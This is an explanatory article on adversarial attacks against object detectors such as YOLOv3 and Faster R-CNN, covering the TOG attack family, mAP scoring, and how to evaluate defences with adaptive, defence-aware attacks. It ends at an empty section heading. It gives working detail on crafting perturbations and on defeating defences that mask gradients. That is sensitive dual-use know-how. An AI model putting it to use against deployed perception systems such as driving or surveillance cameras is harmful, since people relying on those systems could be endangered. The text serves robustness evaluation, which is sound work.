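# Testing object-detection attacks such as TOG against defences, and adapting them when the defence is known

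## How detectors work, how they are attacked, and what a defence can change

An object detector is a machine-learning model that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class label ("car", "person") and a confidence score. Driving systems, surveillance cameras and medical-imaging software use object detectors. Like other neural networks, they are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make the model's output wrong. The detector may then miss a pedestrian, report a car on an empty road, or label a stop sign as an umbrella.

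Researchers have proposed many defences, most of them published with a figure for how much accuracy the detector keeps under attack. These figures are hard to check. An attack that defeats an unprotected detector can fail against a protected one because the defence works, or only because nobody adapted the attack to the defence. To tell which, a reader needs to know something about how a detector produces its boxes, how an attacker computes the changes to an image, and how researchers measure the success of attacks and defences.

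### One image through a detector

YOLOv3 (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018) is a fast detector that is a common target in this literature and simple enough to follow from end to end. A 416 × 416 pixel image first passes through the backbone, the part of the network that turns pixels into features, which are grids of numbers describing edges, textures and shapes. The review *YOLOv1 to YOLOv10* (2024) explains that the detector then divides the image into three grids of 13 × 13, 26 × 26 and 52 × 52 cells, with three boxes per cell. That makes 3 × (169 + 676 + 2,704) = 10,647 candidate boxes for every image of this size, regardless of what it shows.

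For each candidate box, the network outputs four coordinates for the box's position and size, an objectness score between 0 and 1 for whether the box contains any object, and a probability for each class. On COCO, a public dataset with 80 classes, this comes to 85 numbers per candidate and about 900,000 per image.

Nearly all of the candidate boxes are useless, so the detector filters them in two steps. It first removes boxes that score below a confidence threshold. Several boxes usually remain around each object, so it then applies non-maximum suppression (NMS). NMS keeps the highest-scoring box of a class, deletes every other box of that class that overlaps it by more than a set limit, and repeats with the next surviving box. Overlap is usually measured by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.

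Faster R-CNN works in two stages. A region proposal network suggests regions that may hold objects, then a second network classifies and refines them. DETR, which is built on the transformer architecture, outputs its final boxes directly, without NMS (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*).

### The training loss

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, a single number for how wrong the output is. For a detector the loss is a sum of three parts, one for each kind of output:

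$$L = L_{\text{obj}} + L_{\text{box}} + L_{\text{class}}$$

The box term measures the distance between predicted and true coordinates, and the class term measures the error in the label. The objectness term deserves to be written out, in the form that Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) use in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*:

$$L_{\text{obj}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\,y_i \log \hat{o}_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-\hat{o}_i)\,\right]$$

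Here $N$ is the number of candidates, $\hat{o}_i$ is the predicted objectness of candidate $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the candidate belongs to a real object and 0 if not. A background candidate adds about 0.01 to the loss if its objectness is 0.01, and about 4.6 if its objectness is 0.99.

The three loss terms apply to different sets of boxes. Redmon and Farhadi's YOLOv3 assigns one candidate to each real object, and unassigned candidates incur only objectness loss. In a picture with three objects, three candidates incur box and class loss, while almost all of the other 10,644 incur only objectness loss (training skips a few that overlap an object well but are not its best match). An attacker who targets objectness can therefore act on candidates across nearly the whole image at once.

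### Perturbations, budgets and one PGD step

An adversarial perturbation $\delta$ is an array of changes, one for each colour value in the image $x$, and the attacked image is $x' = x + \delta$. With no limit on $\delta$ an attacker could simply paint over the picture, so an evaluation has to fix a budget. The most common choice is the L∞ budget:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_j |\delta_j| \le \varepsilon$$

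The attacker may change every value in the image, but each by at most $\varepsilon$. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so $\varepsilon = 8/255$ allows eight steps up or down on each of the 519,168 values in a 416 × 416 colour image. Real attackers face no such limit, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that limits of this type match real threats poorly. They defend these limits as a precise first test, because a model that fails at a small $\varepsilon$ will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

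Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to spend the budget. The attack starts from a random point within it and repeats one step many times:

$$x_{t+1} = \text{Proj}\left[\,x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_{x} L(x_t, y)\right)\right]$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which a small change to each colour value would raise the loss on the correct answer $y$. The sign function keeps this direction and discards the gradient's size. The step size is $\alpha$, and Proj clips any value outside the budget back to the budget's edge.

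With $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and $\alpha = 2/255$, an image value of 120 can range from 112 to 128. If the random start puts it at 125 and the gradient is positive, the first step moves it to 127. The gradient is still positive at the second step, which would take the value to 129, so Proj clips it to 128. By the third step, the rest of the image has also changed and the gradient at this value is negative, so the value drops to 126. Every other value in the image moves at the same time by the same rule. Without the random start, the value would need four steps to get from 120 to the edge of its range, so a three-step attack at this step size could not use the whole budget.

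Adding the gradient raises the loss on the correct answer, and the attacker accepts whatever error results. To cause a particular error, the attacker chooses the desired output, such as an empty list of objects, and subtracts the gradient of the loss computed against that output. TOG (Targeted adversarial Objectness Gradient), a family of attacks that Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020) analyse in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, uses both methods.

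### Scoring a detector: AP50 and mAP

Average precision at an overlap of 0.5, or AP50, is the usual score for one class. *End-to-end training of object class detectors for mean average precision* (2016) describes how to compute it. The method ranks all predicted boxes of the class by confidence and matches each box to the real object it overlaps most, provided that the IoU is above 0.5. The highest-scoring box on each object counts as a true positive, and every other box, including duplicates, counts as a false positive. The method then goes down the ranking and calculates precision and recall after each box. Precision is the share of boxes so far that are true positives, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. Wherever precision dips and later recovers, the method fills in the dip with the higher value. AP50 is the area under the resulting curve of precision against recall.

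Suppose the test images contain three dogs and the detector predicts four boxes. The first, second and fourth in the ranking are correct, and the third lies on a bush. Precision is 1 until two of the three dogs have been found, and 3/4 when the last one turns up. AP50 is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 3/4 = 0.92. An attacker can change the outcome in several ways (T is a true positive, F a false one):

| Change to the boxes | Ranking, highest score first | AP50 |
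|---|---|---|
| None | T, T, F, T | 0.92 |
| The second dog's box vanishes | T, F, T | 0.56 |
| The second dog's box slides to an IoU below 0.5 | T, F, F, T | 0.50 |
| A false box appears with the highest score | F, T, T, F, T | 0.64 |
| A false box appears with the lowest score | T, T, F, T, F | 0.92 |

A missing box lowers recall, so the curve stops at two dogs out of three and the last third of the area is lost. A false box lowers precision only for true boxes ranked below it, which is why the last row shows no damage. Changing a label removes a true positive from the dog class and adds a false positive to another class.

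Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of these scores over all classes, and the attacker tries to lower it. As Redmon and Farhadi point out, mAP uses confidence scores only to rank the boxes within each class. If an attack cuts every score from about 0.9 to about 0.3 without changing the order, mAP stays the same in an evaluation that keeps low-scoring boxes, but a deployed system with a threshold of 0.5 would report no objects.

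Papers also use these names differently. Chow and colleagues use mAP for a mean over classes, whereas Nguyen and colleagues reserve it for a mean over several IoU thresholds. The difference is large. The biggest YOLOv3 model scores 57.9 on COCO at an IoU of 0.5, but 33.0 on COCO's own metric, which averages over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. How the area is computed matters less. The 2007 edition of PASCAL VOC, the other standard dataset, samples precision at 11 recall levels and COCO at 101, according to *A Ranking-based, Balanced Loss Function Unifying Classification and Localisation in Object Detection* (2020). Eleven-point sampling would change the 0.92 above to 0.91.

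### Why detection is not classification

Most of what researchers know about adversarial examples comes from image classifiers, which give one label per image, so an attack succeeds only by changing that label. Winter and colleagues point out that an attack on a detector can succeed by making an object vanish, changing its label or moving its box. Attackers can also make the detector report objects that aren't there, or flood NMS with so many candidates that the detector becomes too slow to use. A defence against one of these attacks does not necessarily stop the others. The survey *Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025) covers only one defence that addresses the slowdown attacks.

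The large number of candidate boxes makes vanishing attacks harder and fabrication attacks easier. Suppose five boxes cover the same dog. On a clean image, NMS keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes the other four. If an attacker suppresses only that box, the second best survives in its place, so a vanishing attack has to push all five below the threshold. A fabrication attack has to make only one of more than 10,000 candidates score high. When an attack targets many objects together, common classes such as "person" dominate the summed loss, and a plain PGD attack may leave rare classes comparatively unharmed. The survey describes a class-wise attack that Chen and colleagues designed to correct this.

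NMS sorts, compares and deletes boxes. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't alter which boxes survive, so attackers can't get a useful gradient from the final list. Instead, they target the candidates before NMS. DAG (Dense Adversary Generation), an early attack on two-stage detectors, raises the overlap limit in the region proposal stage to 0.90, so that far more proposals remain available for the gradient calculation. Daedalus, a fabrication attack, shrinks the predicted boxes until they hardly overlap and NMS has little to delete. According to the survey, it reduced mAP to zero and raised the false positive rate to 99%.

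### Where a defence can act

A defender can intervene at almost any point along this path. Adversarial training changes the weights. During training, the developer attacks each batch of images, typically with PGD, and fits the model to the attacked versions, following the method in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Some developers also change the architecture, for example with layers that process clean and attacked images differently. Input preprocessing leaves the detector unchanged and filters or reconstructs the image first to try to remove the perturbation. Output checks test whether the detections are plausible together. A context consistency check, for instance, flags objects that rarely appear in the same scene. Detector fusion runs several models on the same image and merges their boxes, which helps only if no single perturbation fools most of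 them.

Patch removal defends against a different kind of attacker, who can change a small region of the image as much as they like but nothing outside it. The defence tries to find that region and blank it out or fill it in. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated budget can succeed on a given image. Such proofs take a lot of computation. One method for detectors described in the survey runs the model on about 2,000 random samples per image.

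### Static and defence-aware attacks

An evaluator can attack any defence in two ways. A static attack ignores the defence. Often the evaluator computes the attacked images on the undefended detector, then feeds them to the defended one. A defence-aware, or adaptive, attack is designed for the specific defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines it as an attack constructed after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of the defence and restricted only by the threat model (the agreed budget, goals and access). If the defenders then modify the defence, the evaluator has to redesign the attack too.

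The reason for insisting on the second kind is simple arithmetic. The robustness of a detector at budget $\varepsilon$ is the lowest mAP that any permitted perturbation can produce:

$$R(\varepsilon) = \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \text{mAP}(x+\delta)$$

Nobody can search all permitted perturbations, so nobody can compute this minimum for a detector of realistic size. An attack tries some of them and returns a value at or above the minimum, so its result is an upper bound on robustness. Only a proof gives a lower bound, and only for the images it covers. A static attack also gives an upper bound, but it may be far too high to be informative. Suppose a defended detector scores 70 mAP on clean images, 65 on old attack images and 12 once somebody rewrites the attack. The 65 was only an upper bound, and it was high because the perturbations were tuned to a different model, or perhaps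 because the defence spoils the attacker's gradients without removing the weakness (gradient masking). Carlini and colleagues call resistance to non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient", and consider tests against them of very limited use.

An adaptive attack can still be too weak to test a defence properly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen peer-reviewed defences from leading machine-learning conferences. Nearly all of the original papers had included adaptive attacks, but the new attacks circumvented all thirteen defences. The new attacks were mostly simpler than the originals, and for most of the defences they reduced accuracy to that of a baseline model. None of these defences was designed for object detectors, so the result may not apply to detector defences. But the way detector defences have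 been tested gives no reason to expect them to do better. The 2025 survey found that many had been tested only against PGD, and relatively few against attacks designed for detectors, such as DAG or TOG.

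## The TOG attacks and their results on undefended detectors

TOG first appeared in *TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a technical report from the Georgia Institute of Technology whose first version dates from November 2019. Later in 2020, Chow and colleagues published the conference paper *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, which adds an untargeted variant, a two-stage detector and a comparison with three older attacks. Some formulas and figures changed between the two, so an evaluator who tests a defence against TOG should say which version the code follows.

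### The shared update rule

Training keeps the images fixed and adjusts the detector's weights to lower the loss. TOG keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image:

$$x'_{t+1} = \text{Proj}\left[\,x'_t - \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_{x'_t} L^*(x'_t, O^*)\right)\right], \qquad x'_0 = x$$

Here $O^*$ is the list of objects used as the correct answer in the loss, and $L^*$ is the loss to minimise. The attacker chooses both according to the goal of the attack. Everything else is the ordinary PGD step. *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations for Object Detection* (2026) describes TOG as PGD adapted to detection, with the objective as the main difference.

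TOG starts from the clean image, without the random start that PGD normally uses. Before each step, the attack runs the detector on the current image and checks for the desired result, such as an empty list of boxes. If it finds that result, it stops and returns the image. Otherwise it takes another step, up to a fixed maximum number of steps.

### One target for each goal

In the table below, $O$ is the list of true objects, $D$ is the list of objects the detector reports on the clean image, $D'$ is $D$ with wrong labels, and $\varnothing$ is an empty list. Projection follows every step.

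| Variant | Step | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted (conference paper only) | $x' + \alpha\,\text{sign}\,\nabla L(x', O)$ | Any error |
| Vanishing, technical report | $x' - \alpha\,\text{sign}\,\nabla L(x', \varnothing)$ | No boxes |
| Vanishing, conference paper | $x' - \alpha\,\text{sign}\,\nabla L_{\text{obj}}(x', \varnothing)$ | No boxes |
| Fabrication, technical report | $x' + \alpha\,\text{sign}\,\nabla L(x', D)$ | Many false boxes |
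| Fabrication, conference paper | $x' + \alpha\,\text{sign}\,\nabla L_{\text{obj}}(x', \varnothing)$ | Many false boxes |
| Mislabelling | $x' - \alpha\,\text{sign}\,\nabla L(x', D')$ | Same boxes, wrong labels |

For the vanishing attack, the technical report uses the full loss, and the conference paper uses only the objectness loss. This makes no difference for YOLOv3. The attack's target list of objects is empty, so no candidate incurs box or class loss, and only the objectness term for background candidates remains. The technical report multiplies this term by a constant weight, which has no effect because the attack uses only the sign of the gradient. For Faster R-CNN the two formulas can differ, because the full loss also covers the second network's choice between background and the object classes. SSD, a one-stage detector like YOLO, has no separate objectness score and treats background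 as another class, so an implementation has to use the background score instead.

Using an empty list as the target also gives the vanishing attack a larger gradient on confident detections. Suppose YOLOv3 detects a dog with an objectness $\hat{o}$ of 0.99. An attacker could try to hide the dog by raising the loss on the right answer, which for this candidate is $-\log \hat{o}$. The slope of that term with respect to the raw score (the number that the network turns into a value between 0 and 1) has size $1 - \hat{o}$, or 0.01, so a confident, correct detection contributes almost nothing to the objectness gradient. With an empty list, the term becomes $-\log(1-\hat{o})$, whose slope is $\hat{o}$, or 0.99, which is 99 times as large.

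By the same arithmetic, an untargeted attack should often produce false objects, since background candidates outnumber real ones by thousands and confident detections barely count. The four sample images that Chow and colleagues show for Faster R-CNN fit this pattern. The untargeted attack produced false objects in three and left no detections in the fourth. Four images are too few to confirm the pattern, but they do show that one untargeted attack can have quite different effects on different pictures.

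For fabrication, the technical report raises the full loss against the detector's own clean detections. This is nearly the untargeted formula, and it pushes the real detections down as well as background candidates up. The conference paper instead raises objectness everywhere. A candidate's slope is again $\hat{o}$, so one that starts to rise gains weight in the next gradient and tends to keep rising.

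The mislabelling attack keeps all three loss terms. The class term pushes each object's label towards a chosen wrong class, while the objectness and box terms keep the boxes in place. Chow and colleagues choose the wrong class in two ways. The most-likely (ML) attack uses the class with the second-highest probability, and the least-likely (LL) attack uses the class with the lowest. In an example from the technical report, the ML attack turned a person on a bicycle into a dog on a horse, and the LL attack turned both into buses, each with at least 95% confidence. The number of boxes hardly changes under either attack, so a defence that looks for missing or surplus boxes would not detect them.

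The universal variant computes one perturbation for all images. For each training image, the algorithm adds the current perturbation and calculates the further change that would make the objects vanish. It then adds this change to the perturbation and clips the total to the budget. Training ends when a chosen share of the objects has vanished or after a maximum number of passes.

### Results on undefended detectors

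The technical report covers two YOLOv3 models, one with the Darknet53 backbone and one with the smaller MobileNetV1, and two SSD models that take images 300 and 512 pixels wide. The authors attacked the full test sets of PASCAL VOC (4,952 images) and COCO (5,000 images). They used an L∞ budget of 0.031, a step size of 0.008 and 10 iterations. For the universal attack they kept the same budget and trained on 12,800 images for up to 50 passes. The mAP figures are percentages:

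| Detector and dataset | Clean | Vanishing | Fabrication | Mislabelling (ML) | Mislabelling (LL) | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3-Darknet, VOC | 83.43 | 0.31 | 1.41 | 4.58 | 1.73 | 14.16 |
| YOLOv3-MobileNet, VOC | 72.51 | 0.58 | 3.37 | 3.75 | 0.45 | 20.44 |
| SSD300, VOC | 78.09 | 5.58 | 7.34 | 2.81 | 0.78 | 31.80 |
| SSD512, VOC | 79.83 | 9.90 | 8.34 | 2.22 | 0.77 | 46.17 |
| YOLOv3-Darknet, COCO | 54.89 | 0.51 | 5.89 | 7.02 | 0.90 | 12.73 |

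Every attack that Chow and colleagues tailored to the individual image reduced mAP to below 10. The universal perturbation was much weaker, especially on SSD512, which kept more than half of its clean score. The choice of loss matters even without a defence. An evaluator who ran only the vanishing attack on SSD512 would report 9.90 mAP, but the LL mislabelling attack, with the same budget and number of steps, reduced mAP to 0.77.

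The conference paper repeats the measurements with slightly different clean scores (76.11 for SSD300, for example) and adds Faster R-CNN, which fell from 67.37 to 0.14 under the vanishing attack. The vanishing result for YOLOv3-Darknet on VOC barely changed, from 0.31 to 0.32. Fabrication became far more effective, reducing SSD512 to 0.50 instead of 8.34 and YOLOv3-Darknet on COCO to 1.46 instead of 5.89. The new fabrication formula is a likely cause, but the different clean scores show that other details of the set-up also changed.

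An attack can lower mAP without having its intended effect, so Chow and colleagues define a success rate for each goal. For vanishing, it is the share of originally detected objects that no box covers after the attack. For mislabelling, it is the share of those objects that keep their box but get the chosen wrong label. For fabrication, it is the share of images that gain boxes, which is lenient because one extra box counts as a success. The LL attack gave almost every object a wrong label, but gave fewer than 80% of them the chosen one. It still lowered mAP more than the ML attack did on every detector. Testing whether a defence stops a particular kind of error therefore requires the success rate as well as mAP.

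On three of the detectors, vanishing reduced the number of boxes at every confidence threshold tested, fabrication increased it, and mislabelling left it about the same. The low mAP figures therefore do not depend on one convenient threshold.

### What the attacks cost

On YOLOv3-MobileNet, the vanishing attack took 0.37 seconds per image on an Nvidia RTX 2080 Super, a desktop graphics card. Adding the universal perturbation to an image was about 270 times faster, at 0.00136 seconds, but training the perturbation took 8 hours. Counting training, the universal perturbation saves time only after roughly 78,000 images.

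The speed matters to someone attacking live video, where a camera at 30 frames per second leaves 0.033 seconds per frame. It matters much less to an evaluator, because the per-image attack takes 0.37 seconds per image, or about half an hour for the whole VOC test set, and gives a far tighter bound on robustness.

Chow and colleagues call the universal attack black-box because it needs no access to the detector when it is used. However, they trained each perturbation on the same detector they attacked with it, so the universal column in the table measures white-box attacks with perturbations computed in advance. The technical report's only evidence for transfer is one example image. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) reports that TOG has nearly 100% success in white-box tests but transfers poorly.

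### How DAG, RAP and UEA differ

The conference paper compares untargeted TOG with three older attacks on Faster R-CNN. All three need the region proposal network, so they cannot attack YOLO or SSD directly. They also use different parts of the loss.

DAG works on class scores. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, give each proposed region a random wrong class and minimise

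$$\sum_{n}\left[f_{\text{correct}}(x', n) - f_{\text{wrong}}(x', n)\right]$$

where $f$ is the score of a class for region $n$. Each step includes only the regions that the detector still classifies correctly. A perturbation also changes which regions the network proposes, and the detector might classify the new ones correctly. This is why DAG loosens NMS in the proposal stage, which raises the number of regions from about 300 to about 3,000 per image and leaves few places for a correct new region to appear. One of the Faster R-CNN models fell from 72.07 mAP to 3.36. When the authors shuffled the values of the perturbation at random, the same model scored 71.97, so the damage came from the pattern and not from the amount of change.

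RAP (Robust Adversarial Perturbation) works on objectness and box position inside the region proposal network. Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models*, minimise

$$\sum_{j} z_j\left[\log s_j + \|\Delta_j - \tau\|^2\right]$$

where $s_j$ is the objectness of proposal $j$, $\Delta_j$ holds its predicted shifts in position and size, and $z_j$ is 1 only for proposals that overlap a real object and score above 0.4. The first part lowers objectness. The second pulls the shifts towards $\tau$, which the authors set to 100,000, so that any proposal that survives has a badly misplaced box. RAP has no L∞ budget. It stops after 210 steps, when no such proposals remain, or when the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of image quality, falls below 30 decibels. That limit corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 8 steps on the 0–255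 scale, and single values may change by much more. On 3,000 COCO images, RAP cut a Faster R-CNN model from 59.2 to 5.1 mAP, while Gaussian noise cut it only to 58.7.

UEA (Unified and Efficient Adversary) trains a generator network to produce perturbations, so it needs no gradient steps when it attacks an image. The generator learns from DAG's classification loss and a second loss that pushes the backbone's feature maps towards random values. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection* (2018), which introduced UEA, reports that it is 1,000 times as fast as earlier attacks.

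Chow and colleagues measured all four on the same Faster R-CNN model, which scores 67.37 on clean VOC images. The times include 0.14 seconds for detection:

| Attack | What the loss acts on | mAP under attack | Largest change to a value | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOG | Objectness, boxes and classes | 2.64 | 8/255 | 1.68 |
| DAG | Classes of proposed regions | 3.56 | 6/255 | 7.99 |
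| RAP | Objectness and boxes of proposals | 4.78 | 21/255 | 4.04 |
| UEA | Classes and backbone features | 18.07 | 87/255 | 0.17 |

TOG left the detector with the lowest mAP, but the attacks did not have equal budgets. DAG came within one point of TOG with smaller changes, and it left about half of the pixel values untouched. TOG changed nearly all of them, because the sign function moves every value by a full step however little it matters to the loss. UEA made the most visible changes and still did worst, partly because its generator produces 300 × 300 images, which had to be enlarged to 600 × 600. At its native size, UEA reduced the detector's mAP to 3.86.

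Resizing also weakened the other attacks. After images attacked at 600 × 600 were shrunk to 300 × 300, mAP recovered to 50.15 for TOG, 58.45 for RAP and 62.89 for DAG, compared with 65.33 for clean images at the smaller size. A defence that only shrinks its input would appear very effective against DAG images made at 600 × 600, but an attacker who knew about the shrinking could compute the perturbation at 300 × 300 from the start.

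The parts of the detector that an attack relies on suggest what can block it. RAP targets the region proposal network, so replacing or hardening that network can block the attack even if the rest of the detector remains just as vulnerable. A UEA generator is trained on the features of one backbone, so retraining the backbone could make its perturbations ineffective without making the detector robust. TOG relies on no special component, but it needs a usable gradient through the entire detector, and a defence that disrupts the gradient can stop it. The loss terms are not cleanly separated, however. *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (2019) depicts a one-stage detector as a shared base network that feeds both classification and localisation, so a perturbation aimed at the classes also alters the features used to predict the boxes, and protecting one output does not isolate it from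 attacks on the other.

### TOG as a baseline for testing a defence

The detectors in these experiments date from 2018 or earlier, and TOG is no longer the strongest published attack. *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (2025) claims gains of up to 83% over existing methods. TOG's original settings are still in use, however. *Investigating the Transferability of TOG Adversarial Attacks in YOLO Models* (Manasut, Ibtasham and colleagues, 2025) used them to run the fabrication attack on YOLOv3, YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 models trained on images of ships, and found that the perturbations generated on each model did the most damage to that model.

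The old figures are most useful as a check on the attack code. Before attacking a defended detector, an evaluator should run the attack on the same detector without the defence and confirm that mAP falls close to zero. If YOLOv3-Darknet still scores 30 mAP on VOC under the vanishing attack, the code has a fault, and a high score on the defended model would not show that the defence works. Adding random noise of the same size, as Li and colleagues did, gives a second reference point. If the noise lowers the defended detector's mAP as much as the attack does, the defence has either neutralised the attack or blocked its gradient.

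Settings that pass this check may still be too weak for a defended model. On the 0–255 scale, the budget of 0.031 is 7.9 and the step of 0.008 is 2.04, which Manasut and colleagues write as 8 and 2. As in the earlier PGD example, a value that starts from the clean image needs four steps to reach its limit, and crossing from one limit to the other takes eight. If the first four of the ten steps push a value to the wrong limit, the remaining six cannot bring it to the opposite one. This rarely matters on an undefended detector, because the first gradients already point in a useful direction. A defence can make the loss surface more irregular, so that early gradients are misleading, and steps this large relative to the budget can then make the detector seem more robust than it is. *LipSSD* (2026), which tests a detector designed for robustness, runs TOG for 50 iterations and DAG for 100.

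Starting from the clean image causes a different problem if the defence makes the gradient exactly zero there. The sign function then returns zero, so no pixel value changes in any of the 10 steps. The attack returns the clean image, and the evaluator would record perfect robustness. A clean start also makes the attack deterministic, apart from any randomness in the defence, so repeating it doesn't help. With random starts, the evaluator can run the attack several times per image and keep the worst result for the detector.

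Early stopping saves time on an undefended model, but it returns the first image that fools the detector, which may have only just crossed the detection threshold. A slight blur or a change in the model's weights can then make the detector find the object again. Against a defence, the attack should continue past its first success to gain a larger margin, and it should measure success on the output of the complete defended system.

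Each TOG variant optimises only one loss. If a defence protects objectness, the vanishing attack may fail while mislabelling still works, and the SSD512 results differ widely between variants even without a defence. The evaluator should run all the variants and report the lowest mAP as well as the separate results. The extra computing time is manageable. At the speed measured for YOLOv3-MobileNet, 50 steps on every VOC test image would take about two and a half hours per variant, or about a day with ten random starts.

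## Deciding what the attacker knows

Every TOG step uses a gradient through the detector, so the attacker needs the detector's weights. A defence adds parts such as a filter in front of the detector, a rule for rejecting suspicious images or a random number generator. Before testing, the evaluator has to decide which of these the attacker knows, because the same final mAP can support very different conclusions depending on that choice.

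Winter and colleagues use the customary three levels. A white-box attacker knows the architecture, the weights, the training procedure and the training data. A black-box attacker can only send images to the model and observe its predictions. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture without the weights. Researchers use these names loosely, however, so Athalye, Carlini and Wagner recommend in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a threat model list each item the attacker knows. For a defended detector, the list should cover at least these parts:

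| Part of the system | What the attacker gains by knowing it | What a high score may mean if the attacker doesn't know it |
|---|---|---|
| Detector weights | Exact gradients through the detector | Perturbations from other models don't transfer to this one |
| Preprocessing | Perturbations designed to survive the filter | The filter removes only perturbations made without it |
| Confidence, NMS and rejection thresholds | A loss that spends the budget only on boxes that still count | The attack stopped too early or wasted its budget |
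| Distribution of the random numbers | A gradient averaged over many draws | The attack fitted one draw and failed on the next |
| Random seed | A fixed model with no randomness left | The defence may be sound, if it draws new numbers for each image |

An evaluator can reasonably withhold only the random seed from the attacker. A deployed system can draw new random values for every image, whereas its weights and filters may stay the same for months and exist in many copies. Athalye and colleagues gave their attacker the distribution of the random numbers but not the values drawn.

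Randomness can also help the attacker. Tramèr and colleagues tested a randomised classifier that misclassified unmodified test images 5–10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit the same image until the classifier got it wrong. At an error rate of 5%, 30 independent tries (one second of video) would have a 79% chance of producing at least one error.

The limits on the attacker should not include computing time. Athalye and colleagues would not call one defence more robust than another just because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one.

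### Full knowledge or less

An attacker who knows the whole system can always ignore some of that knowledge. True robustness against this attacker is therefore never higher than robustness against someone who knows less:

$$R_{\text{full}}(\varepsilon) \le R_{\text{partial}}(\varepsilon)$$

The main argument for testing with full knowledge is that a detector that withstands every full-knowledge attack within a budget also withstands every less informed attack within the same budget, while the converse does not hold. True robustness to full-knowledge attacks therefore cannot exceed true robustness to less informed ones. If measured robustness is higher under the full-knowledge attack, that attack was too weak.

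The other argument is that a defence should not depend on secrecy. *Adversarial robustness via stochastic regularization of neural activation sensitivity* (2020) uses a term from cryptanalysis, "security by obscurity", to describe any defence that fails against adaptive attacks. Such a defence works only as long as nobody finds out how it works. An attacker can find out if the method is published, or if the detector is inside a product they can buy and take apart.

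Testing weaker attackers is still useful. The operator of a camera network may want to know what an outsider could do this year, and most outsiders do not have the weights. Some defences also gain protection from secrecy. One of the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke rebuilds each image from patches of clean images, and they concede that it may be stronger against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how it rebuilds them. They still consider a threat model compelling only if the attacker knows at least the architecture and the training algorithm and can query the model.

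Running both tests shows how much of the protection depends on secrecy. In the earlier example, the defended detector scores 65 mAP on old attack images and 12 after somebody adapts the attack. If the evaluator made the old images using the same detector weights without the defence, the two attackers differ only in what they know about the defence. At least 53 of the 65 points then depend on the attacker's ignorance. Those points may still be useful to an operator who can keep the defence secret, but they don't count as white-box robustness.

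### How adaptive attacks became the rule

The insistence on giving the attacker full knowledge comes from research on image classifiers. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine had been presented as robust to white-box attacks, but without proof. Seven of them appeared robust because of gradient masking.

A defence can mask gradients in several ways. A rounding step has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so no gradient passes through it. A random transformation changes the gradient from one run to the next. A defence that feeds an image through a network many times can make the gradient vanish or explode. Athalye and colleagues developed a countermeasure for each case, including BPDA, which substitutes a smooth function when computing the gradient, and EOT, which averages the gradient over random draws.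 Of the seven defences that relied on masking, six failed completely and one partially. The two that did not rely on it both used forms of adversarial training, and the new attacks did not refute the claims made for them.

Thermometer encoding was one of the seven. It replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that on a ten-level scale 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Because the encoding moves in jumps, it has no usable slope. Its developers reported 50% accuracy at a budget of 0.031, and BPDA reduced this to 0%. With adversarial training added, reported accuracy was 80%, but the new attack reduced it to 30%. Adversarial training alone kept about 50%, so adding the encoding had made the model worse. There was already a clue in the developers' own results, where images made on a different model lowered accuracy to 67% but their white-box attack, which used more knowledge of the defended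 model, lowered it only to 80%.

Another defence resized and padded each image at random. Its developers dismissed an attack over a larger set of random patterns as "computationally impossible", and reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest test. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten draws.

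The paper lists five signs of gradient masking:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget does not increase the success rate.

Other researchers then began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the five signs do not cover every case of masking. They focus on defences that inject random noise into the network, which often owe most of their apparent robustness to masked gradients. An evaluator who sees one of the signs has good reason to distrust the attack, but a defence that shows none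 of them may still mask its gradients.

According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences whose developers tested adaptive attacks rose from almost zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They still broke thirteen defences. Many developers had reused an adaptive attack on an earlier defence without redesigning it for their own. Because the tools for a proper test already existed, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the problem was method. They documented how they found each attack, including their failed attempts.

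### From a defence to an attack on it

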